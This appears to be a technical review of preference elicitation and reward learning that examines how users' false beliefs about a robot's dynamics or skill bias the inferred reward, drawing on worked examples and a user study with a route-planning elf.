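The problem can't be solved exactly because there are infinitely many possible utility functions. On a test problem with four outcomes and six decisions, Boutilier's approximation violated the equation by about 2.5 per cent on average. It needed more than three hours of advance computation on a computer of the time, and then chose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was so loose that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. No real users took part in these tests.

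### Preferences inside a plan

When the options are whole plans, there are usually too many to list. *A preference elicitation framework for automated planning* (Mantik, Li and Porteous, 2022) addresses elicitation for planning programs. In the earlier *Preference-Guided Planning* (2018), the program asks an expert for preferences while it builds the plan, because experts may struggle to give useful ones if they don't know how the planner works. A robot can't always interview a new user before starting work, so it may have to ask during the task and weigh the annoyance of each question against the benefit (Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, 2021, *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning*).

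Goal refinement fills in the details that someone has left open in a goal. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022) writes preferences into a common type of software agent that has explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The preferences are rules in an extended form of CP-nets. A rule can depend on the agent's own beliefs, such as which restaurant it is in, or refer to values that nobody has listed, such as "any other wine".

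Their example agent has the goal of going to a restaurant and ordering a meal, with neither specified. It is already in a French restaurant, where it can choose from two soups, two main courses and two wines. Its rules favour staying where it is, fish over meat in a French restaurant, vegetable soup with fish, and red wine with vegetable soup, so it orders vegetable soup, fish and red wine. If it had been at home and been asked for a meal with meat, it would have gone to the Italian restaurant and ordered meat with fish soup and white wine.

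The agent never asks anyone a question. It compares each option with every other option, so its running time grows in proportion to $n m^2$ for $n$ rules and $m$ options. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues provide a working program but no experiment with users. A rule that prefers good leaves would have solved the problem in Mechergui and Sreedharan's tea example, but only if someone had thought to write it.

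### Comparing behaviours

Most people can tell good bicycle riding from bad, even though it is hard to write a reward function for riding or to demonstrate the right movements to a robot. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes a method in which an expert compares two short trajectories, or runs of behaviour, that start from the same state. The expert says which is closer to the behaviour they want. Because the expert only has to recognise the difference, the expert and the program need no shared vocabulary.

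Wilson and colleagues use a prior over policies instead of one over reward functions. If the expert has policy $\theta$ in mind, the probability that they prefer trajectory $\xi_i$ to $\xi_j$ is

$$P(\xi_i \text{ preferred} \mid \theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_j, \theta) - d(\xi_i, \theta)}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $d(\xi, \theta)$ is the average distance between the trajectory $\xi$ and what policy $\theta$ would have done from the same start, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the answers, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both trajectories are equally far from the expert's policy, the expert is equally likely to pick either. If one is closer by $\sigma$, the expert picks it 84 per cent of the time.

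Wilson and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the trajectories on four standard control problems. Query by disagreement draws two policies that fit the answers so far and looks for a starting state from which they would behave very differently. Expected belief change considers many possible pairs of trajectories and picks the pair whose answer should change the program's beliefs the most. The trajectories lasted ten steps, except in the bicycle problem, where they lasted 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding. The "expert" was another program, which compared each trajectory with a policy that the researchers had designed by hand. The learning program found good policies, and choosing queries actively could be much more efficient than choosing them at random.

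Zhang and colleagues give the robot only one question, with $k$ options, so it has to choose carefully. They show that the best question of this kind can always be a choice between policies that the robot could actually follow. An operator picks the policy that is best under her own reward function, so a query $q$ that offers a set of policies leads to an expected value of

$$\sum_r \psi(r)\, \max_{\pi \in q} V_r^\pi$$

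if the robot then follows the policy she picks. With the two vacuum policies as the options, this gives the same 5.8 as before.

Because the number of possible sets of policies is enormous, the method builds the query one policy at a time, adding whichever policy would raise this sum the most. This guarantees at least a fraction $1 - \bigl(\tfrac{k-1}{k}\bigr)^k$ of the best possible value, which is 75 per cent for two options and about 70 per cent for three. Whole policies are hard for a person to read, so the robot then looks for a set of short trajectories for which the operator's answer would best predict her choice between the policies. In experiments, this could outperform earlier ways of choosing trajectories, particularly when the operator had only a few to compare. The method assumes that the operator is certain of her preferences and of how to answer, and that only the reward function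 is uncertain.

Comparisons are also a standard way to train generative models such as language models, usually by fitting a reward model to people's choices and then training the generative model to score well on it. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, note that the trained model can exploit errors in the reward model. They instead use noisy comparisons between trajectories to look for the best policy directly, for example in conversations with several turns. Their method can use existing comparisons, which may be biased or unrepresentative.

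### Asking without probabilities

The calculations so far depend on a prior, which may be little more than a guess. Minimax regret avoids this. The regret of a policy under a given reward function is how far it falls short of the best policy for that function. The system chooses the policy whose greatest possible regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \max_r \Bigl(\max_{\pi'} V_r^{\pi'} - V_r^\pi\Bigr).$$

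In the vacuum example, skipping the living room has a regret of 6 if the owner has the living-room reward function, while cleaning only the living room has a regret of at most 3. The minimax-regret choice is therefore to clean only the living room. Skipping it is better on average, but minimax regret does not take into account the 70 per cent probability of the even reward function.

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) treat writing a reward function as a preference elicitation problem. They try to learn the reward function only precisely enough to find an optimal or near-optimal policy.

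*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) uses minimax regret to decide which side effects an agent should ask the user about. The agent changes only the features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. This is safe but can be inefficient, so the agent may ask about features that nobody has mentioned.

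Suppose a household robot has to take laundry to the utility room. Its permitted route takes 10 minutes. Another route takes 4 minutes but would leave the study door open, and a third takes 6 minutes but would dirty a carpet. The robot may ask the user about only one of these changes. If it asks about the door and the user says yes, it takes the fastest route and loses no time. If the user says no, it takes the 10-minute route and loses at most 4 minutes, if the user would have allowed it to dirty the carpet. If it asks about the carpet and the user says no, it could lose 6 minutes, if the user would have allowed the open door. The robot should therefore ask about the door, which limits its greatest possible loss to 4 minutes instead of 6. It does not need to estimate how likely the user is to say yes.

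*On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, a shorter version of the paper, reports experiments in which the method was faster than a more exhaustive search and found better queries than the best known heuristic.

### A written reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design in 2017. The method treats a reward function that a person has already written as evidence of what the person wants, not as a full statement of it. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe the method's aim as finding a single reward function that applies both in the environment the person had in mind and in the one the system faces.

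The likelihood comes from noisy-rational choice. The person is more likely to write a reward function if the behaviour it produces, in the environment they have in mind, is good by their true reward function. If $\tilde r$ is the written function, $\tilde M$ is the environment they have in mind, and $\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that $\tilde r$ would produce there, then

$$P(\tilde r \mid r, \tilde M) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, V_r^{\pi_{\tilde r}}(\tilde M)\bigr).$$

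For example, someone might write the reward function "one point per clean room" for a mopping robot while thinking of a flat with tiled floors. The robot is then used in a flat where mopping would ruin the carpet in one room. It considers two possibilities for the true reward function, one that ignores carpets and one that subtracts 20 points for a ruined carpet. Both give every behaviour the same score in the tiled flat, so the person is equally likely to have written this function under either, and the robot can't learn from it whether ruining a carpet matters. If the robot starts out thinking the two are equally likely, the average value of mopping the carpet is $\frac{1}{2}(+1) + \frac{1}{2}(-19) = -9$, so it should leave the carpet alone or ask.

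The written function would have been more informative if the person had been thinking of a flat with a carpet. They could then have added a penalty for ruining it, so leaving the penalty out would be strong evidence that they don't mind. Suppose that flat also has five rooms, one of them carpeted, and that the person could only write the function with or without the penalty. At $\beta = 1$, someone who doesn't mind a ruined carpet would leave the penalty out about 73 per cent of the time, since the robot would then clean five rooms instead of four. Someone who does mind would almost never leave it out, because the result would be worth $-15$ to them, compared with 4 if they included it.

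### Letting a language model ask

Most of these methods need someone to specify the possible questions and answers in advance. A language model can write its own questions and interpret replies written in ordinary language. One way to combine this with Bayesian elicitation is to have the language model estimate how likely a reply would be under each candidate reward function.

Suppose the vacuum's owner, asked about the living room, replies that guests always end up in there. A language model might estimate that 20 per cent of owners with the living-room reward function would say something like this, compared with 5 per cent of those with the even one. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the living-room function from 30 to 63 per cent. Cleaning only the living room is now worth about 6.7, so the robot changes its plan. These figures are invented, and in practice the result would be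 only as good as the language model's estimates of what different people tend to say. The language model could also suggest candidate reward functions, but if the owner's real one is not among them, asking more questions will not find it.

A language model also has to recognise when a question is worth asking. The models Sikes and Sreedharan tested did not ask questions unless prompted, so designers may need to build in some version of the value-of-information calculation. Replies in ordinary language also often mix different kinds of information. If an owner says "guests sit in there, so send it in first", the robot can use the reason for wanting the room clean, but following the instruction would trap it.

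### What the question is about

Mechergui and Sreedharan make the same objection to preference elicitation, reward uncertainty and goal refinement, but a person needs to know different things to answer different queries.

| The query is about | Example | Methods | What the person has to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome | "Would you rather have four clean rooms or a clean living room?" | Standard gambles, comparisons of flats, permission for side effects | Little or nothing about the system |
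| A behaviour | "Which of these two runs is better?" | Trajectory and policy comparisons | What the behaviour leads to, unless the query shows it |
| An instruction | "What should I aim for?" | Inverse reward design, written preference rules | What the system will do with the instruction |

An owner can say which rooms they want clean without knowing anything about robot vacuums. Comparing behaviours takes more knowledge. If a video shows the robot's whole run, including the state of the flat at the end, the owner can judge the result directly, so the comparison is almost a question about outcomes. If it shows only ten steps, the owner has to imagine the rest using their own model of the robot. To write a reward function or a rule, they have to predict how the robot will act on it from start to finish.

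Small changes in wording can turn one kind of query into another. "May I leave the study door open?" asks about an outcome, but "May I go through the study?" asks about a behaviour, and the user may agree to it without realising that the robot can't close doors. "Shall I clean the living room?" also sounds like a question about an outcome. An owner who thinks the robot can clean all five rooms will take it as a choice between five clean rooms and four, when the actual choice is between one and four.

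Answers to questions about outcomes can still depend on what a person believes about the system. An owner might say they would rather have only the living room clean tonight because they expect the robot to do the other rooms in the morning. To rule this out, the question would have to describe the state of the flat for the whole period the owner cares about, which might make it too long to answer.

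## Where do these methods assume correct beliefs, and what goes wrong when the beliefs are false?

In a short passage of *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan discuss five areas of research: model elicitation, preference elicitation, resolving reward uncertainty, goal refinement and knowledge tracing. They accept that this work is closely related to theirs, since it also tries to get information about a model from a user or another agent. But they call it "fundamentally incompatible with our setting", because none of it currently lets a system use what people say when they have false beliefs about that system. The version they published at the AAAI conference in 2024 has a new subtitle but keeps the wording of this passage.

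The passage uses "currently" to describe a gap in the literature, which a single new paper could fill, but "fundamentally" suggests the stronger claim that something about the methods prevents them from filling it. To see which is right, we need to find where the user's beliefs should enter the calculation.

### The missing term

Someone who chooses between two behaviours has to imagine where each one leads, and does this with their own model of the system. Their answer therefore depends on their reward function $r$ and also on the dynamics they believe in, written here as $\hat T$. Under noisy-rational choice, the probability that they pick behaviour $c$ in query $q$ is

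$$P(c \mid q, r, \hat T) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, V_r^{c}(\hat T)\bigr)}{\sum_{c' \in q} \exp\bigl(\beta\, V_r^{c'}(\hat T)\bigr)},$$

where $V_r^{c}(\hat T)$ is the value that $c$ would have if the system worked the way the user thinks it does. The system doesn't know $\hat T$, so it should average over the possibilities. If people's beliefs about the system are unrelated to what they want, this gives

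$$P(r \mid c, q) \propto \psi(r) \sum_{\hat T} P(\hat T)\, P(c \mid q, r, \hat T).$$

The standard methods use the system's own dynamics $T$ in place of the user's believed dynamics $\hat T$. They therefore assume that the user judges behaviour by the same dynamics the system plans with (the matched-dynamics assumption), which amounts to treating the user's beliefs as certain to be correct.

In Zhang and colleagues' 2017 method, the robot calculates the value of every policy using its own transition function, and the method assumes that the operator will pick the policy this calculation ranks highest.

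Wilson and colleagues' program predicts the expert's answer by running each candidate policy in a simulator of the dynamics. An expert who thinks the robot vacuum can cross hardwood would compare the trajectories with a run that the simulator never produces. The model's noise averages to zero, so the model cannot represent an expert who errs in the same direction every time.

Gong and Zhang had pointed out the assumption in reward learning before Mechergui and Sreedharan did. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine had also pointed it out in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour.

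### A safe path that looks dangerous

In an example with invented numbers, a warehouse robot can deliver a parcel by a short path along the edge of a loading dock or by a long path past the back shelves. It never falls off the edge. The user only wants speed, which makes the edge path worth 4 and the long path worth 0. The robot also considers the hypothesis that the user wants it to look over the shelves on the way, which would add 8 to the long path's value. It initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely. A fall would subtract 100 under either hypothesis, but the robot leaves this out because it knows it won't fall.

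The user, however, believes the edge path has a 0.2 chance of a fall. They value it at $4 - 0.2 \times 100 = -16$, so they choose the long path. At $\beta = 1$, the probability of this choice is as follows.

| Dynamics used to interpret the choice | If the user only wants speed | If the user also wants the shelves checked | Odds in favour of the shelves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's (no falls) | 1.8% | 98.2% | 55 to 1 |
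| The user's (0.2 chance of a fall) | Over 99.999% | Over 99.999% | 1 to 1 |

If the inference uses the robot's own dynamics, one choice moves the odds from even to $e^4$ (about 55 to 1) in favour of the wrong hypothesis, and three such choices move them to $e^{12}$ (about 160,000 to 1). The robot then takes the long path every time, which is worth 0 to the user instead of 4.

If the robot interprets the choice using the user's beliefs, the odds stay even. A user who is that worried about a fall would take the long path whether or not they cared about the shelves, so the choice is almost no evidence of whether they do. Interpreting the choice correctly keeps the robot from learning something false, but to learn the preference, it needs a question whose answer doesn't depend on the fear of falling. For example, it could offer a choice between the long path and a middle path that is worth 2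 and stays away from the edge. A user who only wants speed would take the middle path 88 per cent of the time, and one who wants the shelves checked would take it about 0.2 per cent of the time.

The robot can avoid the worst of this without knowing exactly what the user believes. Suppose it allowed a 10 per cent chance that the user expects falls at this rate. Three choices of the long path would then give odds of 9.5 to 1 instead of 160,000 to 1, and further choices could never raise them above 10 to 1.

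### Why more answers make it worse

Random mistakes tend to cancel out. A user who knew the edge was safe would still pick the long path by mistake 1.8 per cent of the time, but their other answers would soon outweigh the mistake. A false belief biases every answer in the same direction, so asking more questions of the same kind makes the robot more certain of the wrong hypothesis.

The belief doesn't have to be extreme to mislead the robot. Anyone who puts the chance of a fall above 4 per cent will think the edge path is worse than the long path. A user who puts it at 3 per cent picks the long path 27 per cent of the time, and the robot eventually settles on the right hypothesis, though more slowly than with a well-informed user. A user who puts it at 5 per cent picks the long path 73 per cent of the time, and the robot settles on the wrong hypothesis.

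The harm from a false belief depends on how much it changes the user's answers, which may have little to do with how wrong the belief is. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray. The error in the inferred rewards followed the change in these people's behaviour more closely than the error in their beliefs, and it was small when their behaviour changed little.

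A lower $\beta$ only delays the mistake. Each choice of the long path multiplies the odds by $e^{4\beta}$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds reach 55 to 1 after ten choices and 160,000 to 1 after thirty. A lower $\beta$ also makes the robot learn more slowly from accurate answers. The mistake disappears only at $\beta = 0$, when the robot ignores everything the user tells it.

Leaving out noise is worse. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operator always picks the best option under her reward function, so any candidate that predicts a different answer gets a probability of zero. In the warehouse, a single choice of the long path would permanently rule out the correct hypothesis, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

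False confidence can also stop the robot from asking. At the start, the robot expects a value of 4 from either path, and it would expect 6 if it could find out for certain what the user wants, so that information is worth 2. After one choice of the long path, the robot values the same information at 0.07, and after three choices at less than 0.0001. If it assigns even a small penalty to bothering the user, it won't ask the question about the middle path that would have exposed the mistake.

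### What people judge when they compare clips

The effect of a false belief also depends on how people judge a short clip of behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares three assumptions a program could make about how people score a clip.

In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of -1. In clip A, the robot takes one step to the left, into a dead end. In clip B, it takes two steps that bring it closer to the treasure. Someone who understands the grid prefers B, but someone who mistakenly believes that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right prefers A.

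The simplest score is the partial return, which adds up the rewards within the clip. It gives A −1 and B −2, so it predicts that people will tend to prefer A whatever they believe about the grid. A program that used this score would draw the wrong conclusion from a user who sensibly chose B. Marklund and Van Roy doubt that people judge clips this way, citing a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues in which the reward functions learned with this score included rewards that people expected later.

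The cumulative advantage measures how far each action falls short of the best available action, including everything that follows. The program calculates this with the true dynamics, in which moving left is a mistake. If a user who believes in the wrap-around prefers A, the program can only fit this preference by inferring a large reward on the left, which is the same error as in the warehouse.

Marklund and Van Roy propose a third score, called the bootstrapped return. For a clip of $n$ steps, it is

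$$V(s_n) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $V(s_n)$ is the person's own estimate of what will follow from the clip's last state. The estimate can be wrong. The program learns $r$ and $V$ together, so the user's false belief shows up as a high $V$ on the left of the grid and leaves $r$ correct. The two can be separated because $V$ depends only on how a clip ends. If two clips end in the same state, $V$ cancels out and the choice between them depends only on $r$.

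Marklund and Van Roy prove that the $r$ found in this way ranks whole futures as the person would, under two conditions. The first is that some reward function describes what the person wants. The second is that the person judges each clip by imagining how things would continue from its last state, and thinks that the clip's effect on the future eventually fades. The second condition excludes a user who believes that one fall would wreck a robot that could otherwise run indefinitely. In simulations, a learning program based on this score efficiently recovered the reward function from choices made under false beliefs.

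This approach doesn't need a model of the user's dynamics, but it needs clips that show the user what really happens. In the warehouse, the robot could show one complete run along the edge and another past the shelves, both ending at the same delivery point. The user would see that the robot didn't fall and could compare the times. However, someone who judges decisions by their risks might still rate the edge run lower, as reckless but lucky, and their false belief would again affect the answer.

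### Can the system notice that nothing fits?

A misreading would do less harm if the system could detect that none of its hypotheses explained the answers. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that most methods infer which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. They study people who correct a robot arm by pushing it while it carries a cup. Suppose someone pushes the arm away because it is too close to their body, but none of the robot's hypotheses include distance from people. The push also brings the cup nearer to the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table.

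Their method checks whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change that the robot noticed. If $u$ is the push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about, and $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can push, the method estimates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\bigl(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\bigr)}.$$

For example, suppose a person can push sideways or down, and the robot's model includes only height. A push of 1 unit down and 0.1 sideways gives $\hat\beta = 100$, so the person probably wanted the cup lower, and the robot learns a lot from the push. A push of 1 unit down and 5 sideways gives $\hat\beta = 0.04$, which suggests that the person wanted something else, so the robot learns very little from it.

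Bobu and colleagues first recorded corrections from 12 people, and $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature that the person was correcting. They then ran a study in which 12 participants corrected the robot while it was learning. When people corrected a feature that the robot didn't know about, the new method kept the robot's behaviour closer to what they wanted than a method that learned from every push. When the robot knew about the feature, the two methods performed equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method.

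*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) later extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot estimates $\beta$ separately for each possible objective. If $\beta$ is low for all of them, the robot can stop and ask for clarification or ignore the input. In one simulated test, the robot's possible objectives covered only efficiency, the table and a laptop, but the demonstration was designed to keep the cup away from a person. The robot's belief ended up spread almost evenly over all the objectives, at the lowest values of $\beta$, so it could detect that none of them explained the demonstration well.

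In these experiments, the robot's list of goals was incomplete. The same check could catch a user's false belief about the robot if the belief led to answers that no hypothesis explained, but the check would fail in the warehouse. Suppose the user has chosen the long path over the edge path ten times, and the robot estimates $\beta$ for each hypothesis. Under the speed hypothesis, the best fit is that the user chooses at random, which gives these ten choices a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Under the shelf hypothesis, their probability is 83 per cent at $\beta = 1$. The robot therefore picks the wrong hypothesis and concludes that the user is reliable.

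Varied questions can give the robot reason to suspect that its hypotheses are incomplete. For example, if the user avoids the edge path but prefers the middle path to the long one, neither hypothesis fits both answers. But suppose the robot also considers a third hypothesis, that the user simply dislikes having it near the edge, with a penalty of 20. The edge path is then worth $4 - 20 = -16$, which is what the mistaken user thinks it is worth. Because this hypothesis predicts the user's answers perfectly, the robot can't detect the mistake from those answers. It would take the middle path and keep avoiding the edge even after someone put up a railing.

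The same thing can happen with any false belief about the dynamics. Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the value that the user assigns to action $a$ in state $s$, given their reward function and their beliefs, and let $\hat V(s)$ be the highest of these values in state $s$. Now define a new reward function

$$r'(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \hat V(s').$$

Under the system's own dynamics, $r'$ gives every action the same value that the user assigns to it. A system that allows any reward function of states and actions can therefore explain all of a mistaken user's choices without attributing any false belief to them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their 2020 paper. A robot may explain an input fairly well with the wrong objective and attribute the rest to noise, and this becomes more likely as the range of objectives grows. They think that only much more, and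 more varied, input would reveal the problem. Even such input would not reveal it if $r'$ were among the hypotheses and the dynamics and the user's beliefs stayed the same.

Even when the check works, it doesn't show what is wrong. The user may care about something the robot can't represent, may have been careless, or may be mistaken about the robot. Ignoring the input is safe in the short term, but it discards evidence of what the user believes.

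### Which methods does the objection apply to?

Questions about final outcomes avoid most of the problem. If the robot asks whether the user would rather have the parcel early, or late with the shelves checked, the likelihood depends only on the values of the two outcomes and includes no dynamics that could be wrong. A user who only wants speed says "early" 98.2 per cent of the time, and this answer multiplies the odds in favour of the right hypothesis by 55, which exactly cancels the effect of misreading one choice of the long path.

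The permission questions that Zhang and colleagues use for side effects work similarly, because the agent itself works out which plans would cause those effects.

The table shows how far the objection applies to each type of method.

| Method | Dynamics used to interpret an answer | Effect of a false belief about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the user's model | The user's | The method is looking for the belief |
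| Model recognition from behaviour | One model for both the person's choices and the results | It confuses what the person expected with what happened |
| Questions about outcomes | None | Small, if the question describes the outcome fully |
| Comparisons of behaviour | The system's | It can reverse the inferred preference |
| Written preference rules | None; the agent follows the rules as written | A rule based on a false belief stays in force |
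| Knowledge tracing | None; it checks answers against correct rules | It shows that knowledge is missing, but not what the person believes instead |

The objection applies best to comparisons of behaviour, which matters because they are widely used. It applies poorly to preference elicitation when the questions are about outcomes, as in standard gambles and choices between flats.

It is wrong about at least one work it cites, because Grover and colleagues' method is meant to learn the teammate's own model, whether or not that model is mistaken. The method also allows for the correct model to be missing from the candidates.

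The word "fundamentally" is also too strong for the methods based on Bayes' rule. They can keep their queries, candidate reward functions and way of updating, and replace $T$ with $\hat T$ in the likelihood. Inverse reward design already does something similar, since it evaluates a written reward function in the environment its author had in mind rather than the one the robot faces. Inferring $\hat T$ may be difficult, but Reddy and colleagues had already learned false beliefs from people's behaviour, and Gong and Zhang had learned both false beliefs and the reward function from ratings. The related-work section of *Goal Alignment* mentions neither paper.

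Mechergui and Sreedharan come close to accepting this in *Expectation Alignment*, a year after their original objection. They cite both papers as ways to learn the user's model, and their own method assumes that model has already been learned. They also describe their method as a form of preference elicitation, one of the areas they had called incompatible. Users answer questions about whether the robot needs to visit or avoid a particular state, which they can do without understanding the robot.

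A narrower version of the objection does seem right, because none of the works that Mechergui and Sreedharan cite appears to use the user's false beliefs to work out what the user wants. Some avoid those beliefs by asking about outcomes, and Grover's method identifies them. Suppose a user who wants good tea asks the robot to climb a ladder that it can't climb. A question about outcomes could replace the request, and Grover's questions could explain it, but neither method would infer from the plan itself that the user wants good tea.

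## Do people's answers depend on what they believe about the system?

The warehouse user who fears a fall is a hypothetical example, and most research on reward learning assumed that real people's feedback depends on their beliefs in this way. Two recent studies tested this assumption by changing what people believed and recording how their feedback changed.

### Planning a route for an elf

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, asked 211 people to help plan routes for Elfie, an elf who has to cross a map of 6 by 12 tiles, full of holes, to reach a cookie. The researchers calculated the best behaviour on every map under two sets of dynamics. The reward function was the same for both, with 10 points for the cookie, −1 for each step and −100 for falling into a hole. On stable ground, Elfie always goes where she means to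 go. On slippery ground, she has a one-in-three chance of slipping towards the hole on any tile next to one, so a route through three such tiles would end in a hole about 70 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense to walk beside holes on stable ground and to detour around them on slippery ground.

Participants saw pictures of grassy and icy ground, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two for the rest of the study. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge and on a route away from it, and they also drew their own routes. These ratings and drawings gave the researchers a baseline for each person's beliefs and habits.

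Participants then received "more information", again at random. Some read that they could relax, because the ground was stable and the edges were completely safe. The others read that they should be careful, because the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Elfie's goal was the same in both cases. Everyone rated the risk of slipping again and then gave feedback in three games, in random order:

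- In the comparison game, they chose between two routes, one suited to stable ground and one to slippery ground.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a route that was already on the map.
- In the intervention game, they placed up to five obstacles. Elfie kept her route up to each obstacle and planned the rest again.

Each game had a practice map and five scored ones. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they could not change their minds by watching her slip or get across. The researchers scored each person's feedback higher the closer it was to the routes for slippery ground and the farther it was from the routes for stable ground. A high score means the person guided Elfie as if the ground were slippery.

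### How much of the effect goes through the belief

If the message about the ground changes people's feedback, it may do so by changing their beliefs or in some other way. Mediation analysis tries to separate these. Let $X$ stand for the message, $M$ for the person's rating of the risk (the mediator) and $Y$ for the feedback score. The analysis fits two equations:

$$M = aX + \text{controls}, \qquad Y = c'X + bM + \text{controls}.$$

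Here $a$ is the effect of the message on the rating, and $b$ is how much feedback varies with the rating among people who read the same message. The product $ab$ is the indirect effect, the part of the message's effect that goes through the belief. The direct effect $c'$ is the rest. The controls include the baseline measures, so the analysis compares people who started with similar beliefs and habits. The table gives the results in standard deviations. A negative effect means that the "stable" message lowered the rated risk or moved feedback towards the edge routes.

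| | Grassy ground | Icy ground |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the message on rated risk ($a$) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Feedback per unit of rated risk ($b$) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect ($ab$) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect ($c'$) | −0.475 | −0.662 |

On grassy ground, the belief accounts for about 56 per cent of the message's total effect, and on icy ground for about 33 per cent. To get the intervals, Shaheen and colleagues drew 20,000 random values of $a$ and $b$ from the range the data allowed and multiplied each pair. Neither interval includes zero. The difference between the settings was −0.267, with an interval from −0.641 to 0.102, so it could easily be due to chance.

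The type of feedback made no detectable difference to the size of either effect. The results therefore don't support replacing comparisons with corrections or an off switch to avoid the problem. However, a study of this size could miss a modest difference between the three types. People judge behaviour in all three, so the experiment doesn't test whether questions about outcomes avoid the problem.

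### What the elf experiment leaves open

Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, we can safely conclude that the messages changed people's feedback. The division into direct and indirect effects is less certain, because the researchers could not assign beliefs at random. Among people who read the same message, a cautious person may rate the edge as more dangerous and also prefer longer routes. Part of $b$ would then reflect caution rather than belief. Adjusting for baseline beliefs and routes should remove some of this, but probably not all.

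A sizeable direct effect remained in both settings, for several possible reasons. Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without recommending a route, but one message began with "BE CAREFUL!" and the other with "Relax", which are close to instructions. This wording may also have changed how much people cared about a fall, which would be a change in their reward function. The direct effect may also be partly a belief effect that the rating missed, because one answer on a five-point scale, about one route, is a crude measure of what someone thinks about a whole landscape.

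Almost all participants (97 per cent) were affiliated with Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. The messages described two extremes, but a user's misconceptions about a real robot may be subtler. Users can also normally watch the robot work, and someone who has seen it cross safely ten times may stop worrying about the edge. However, Shaheen and colleagues point out that a worried user may stop the robot before it reaches it.

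The researchers showed that people with the same goal give different feedback when they hold different beliefs, so a method that assumes matched dynamics misinterprets at least some of that feedback. They did not learn a reward function from the answers or measure how wrong it would be. The error would depend on the maps and on which candidate reward functions the program considered. On some maps, the two groups' feedback might lead to much the same reward function.

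### Beliefs about the agent's skill

A person can understand the world perfectly and still misjudge how well the system will act in it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study this kind of error in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road far from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but if the car will still make mistakes after training, a labeller (someone who gives feedback for training) should prefer the long road.

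Their belief-based preference model puts the labeller's opinion of the agent into the formula for noisy-rational choice. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy the labeller thinks the agent will follow after training. The probability of preferring clip $\sigma_1$ to clip $\sigma_2$ is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta \sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t A^{\hat\pi}(s_t, a_t)\bigr)}{\exp\bigl(\beta \sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t A^{\hat\pi}(s_t, a_t)\bigr) + \exp\bigl(\beta \sum_{\sigma_2} \gamma^t A^{\hat\pi}(s_t, a_t)\bigr)}.$$

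The advantage $A^{\hat\pi}(s,a)$ is how much better it is to take action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow $\hat\pi$ than to follow $\hat\pi$ from the start. If the labeller imagines a perfect agent, this becomes the cumulative-advantage score that Marklund and Van Roy discuss.

An example adapted from the paper shows how a labeller's mistaken belief about the agent can lead training to favour the worse action. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one, which leads to a second choice where one move wins 1 point and the other loses 1 point. Suppose that even after training, the agent will make the losing move 60 per cent of the time. The risky action is then worth −0.2 on average. A labeller who imagines a perfect agent thinks the risky action is worth 1 and prefers it, so training steers the agent towards a gamble it usually loses. Conversely, if the agent would win 90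 per cent of the time but the labeller expects it to lose, the agent learns to play safe and gives up an average of 0.8 points.

### What a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues define an ideal belief, for a given set of comparisons, as one that would lead the labeller to give the answers that train the best policy. It would be ideal to imagine a perfect agent if the labeller could give unlimited answers without error and the agent could learn any policy, but otherwise it may not be.

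They then prove a limit on the damage. Suppose that the labeller's estimate of the value of one action in one state differs from the ideal belief by $\delta$. If $J$ is the expected total reward of the trained policy and $J^*$ is what it would have been with the ideal belief, then

$$J \ge J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

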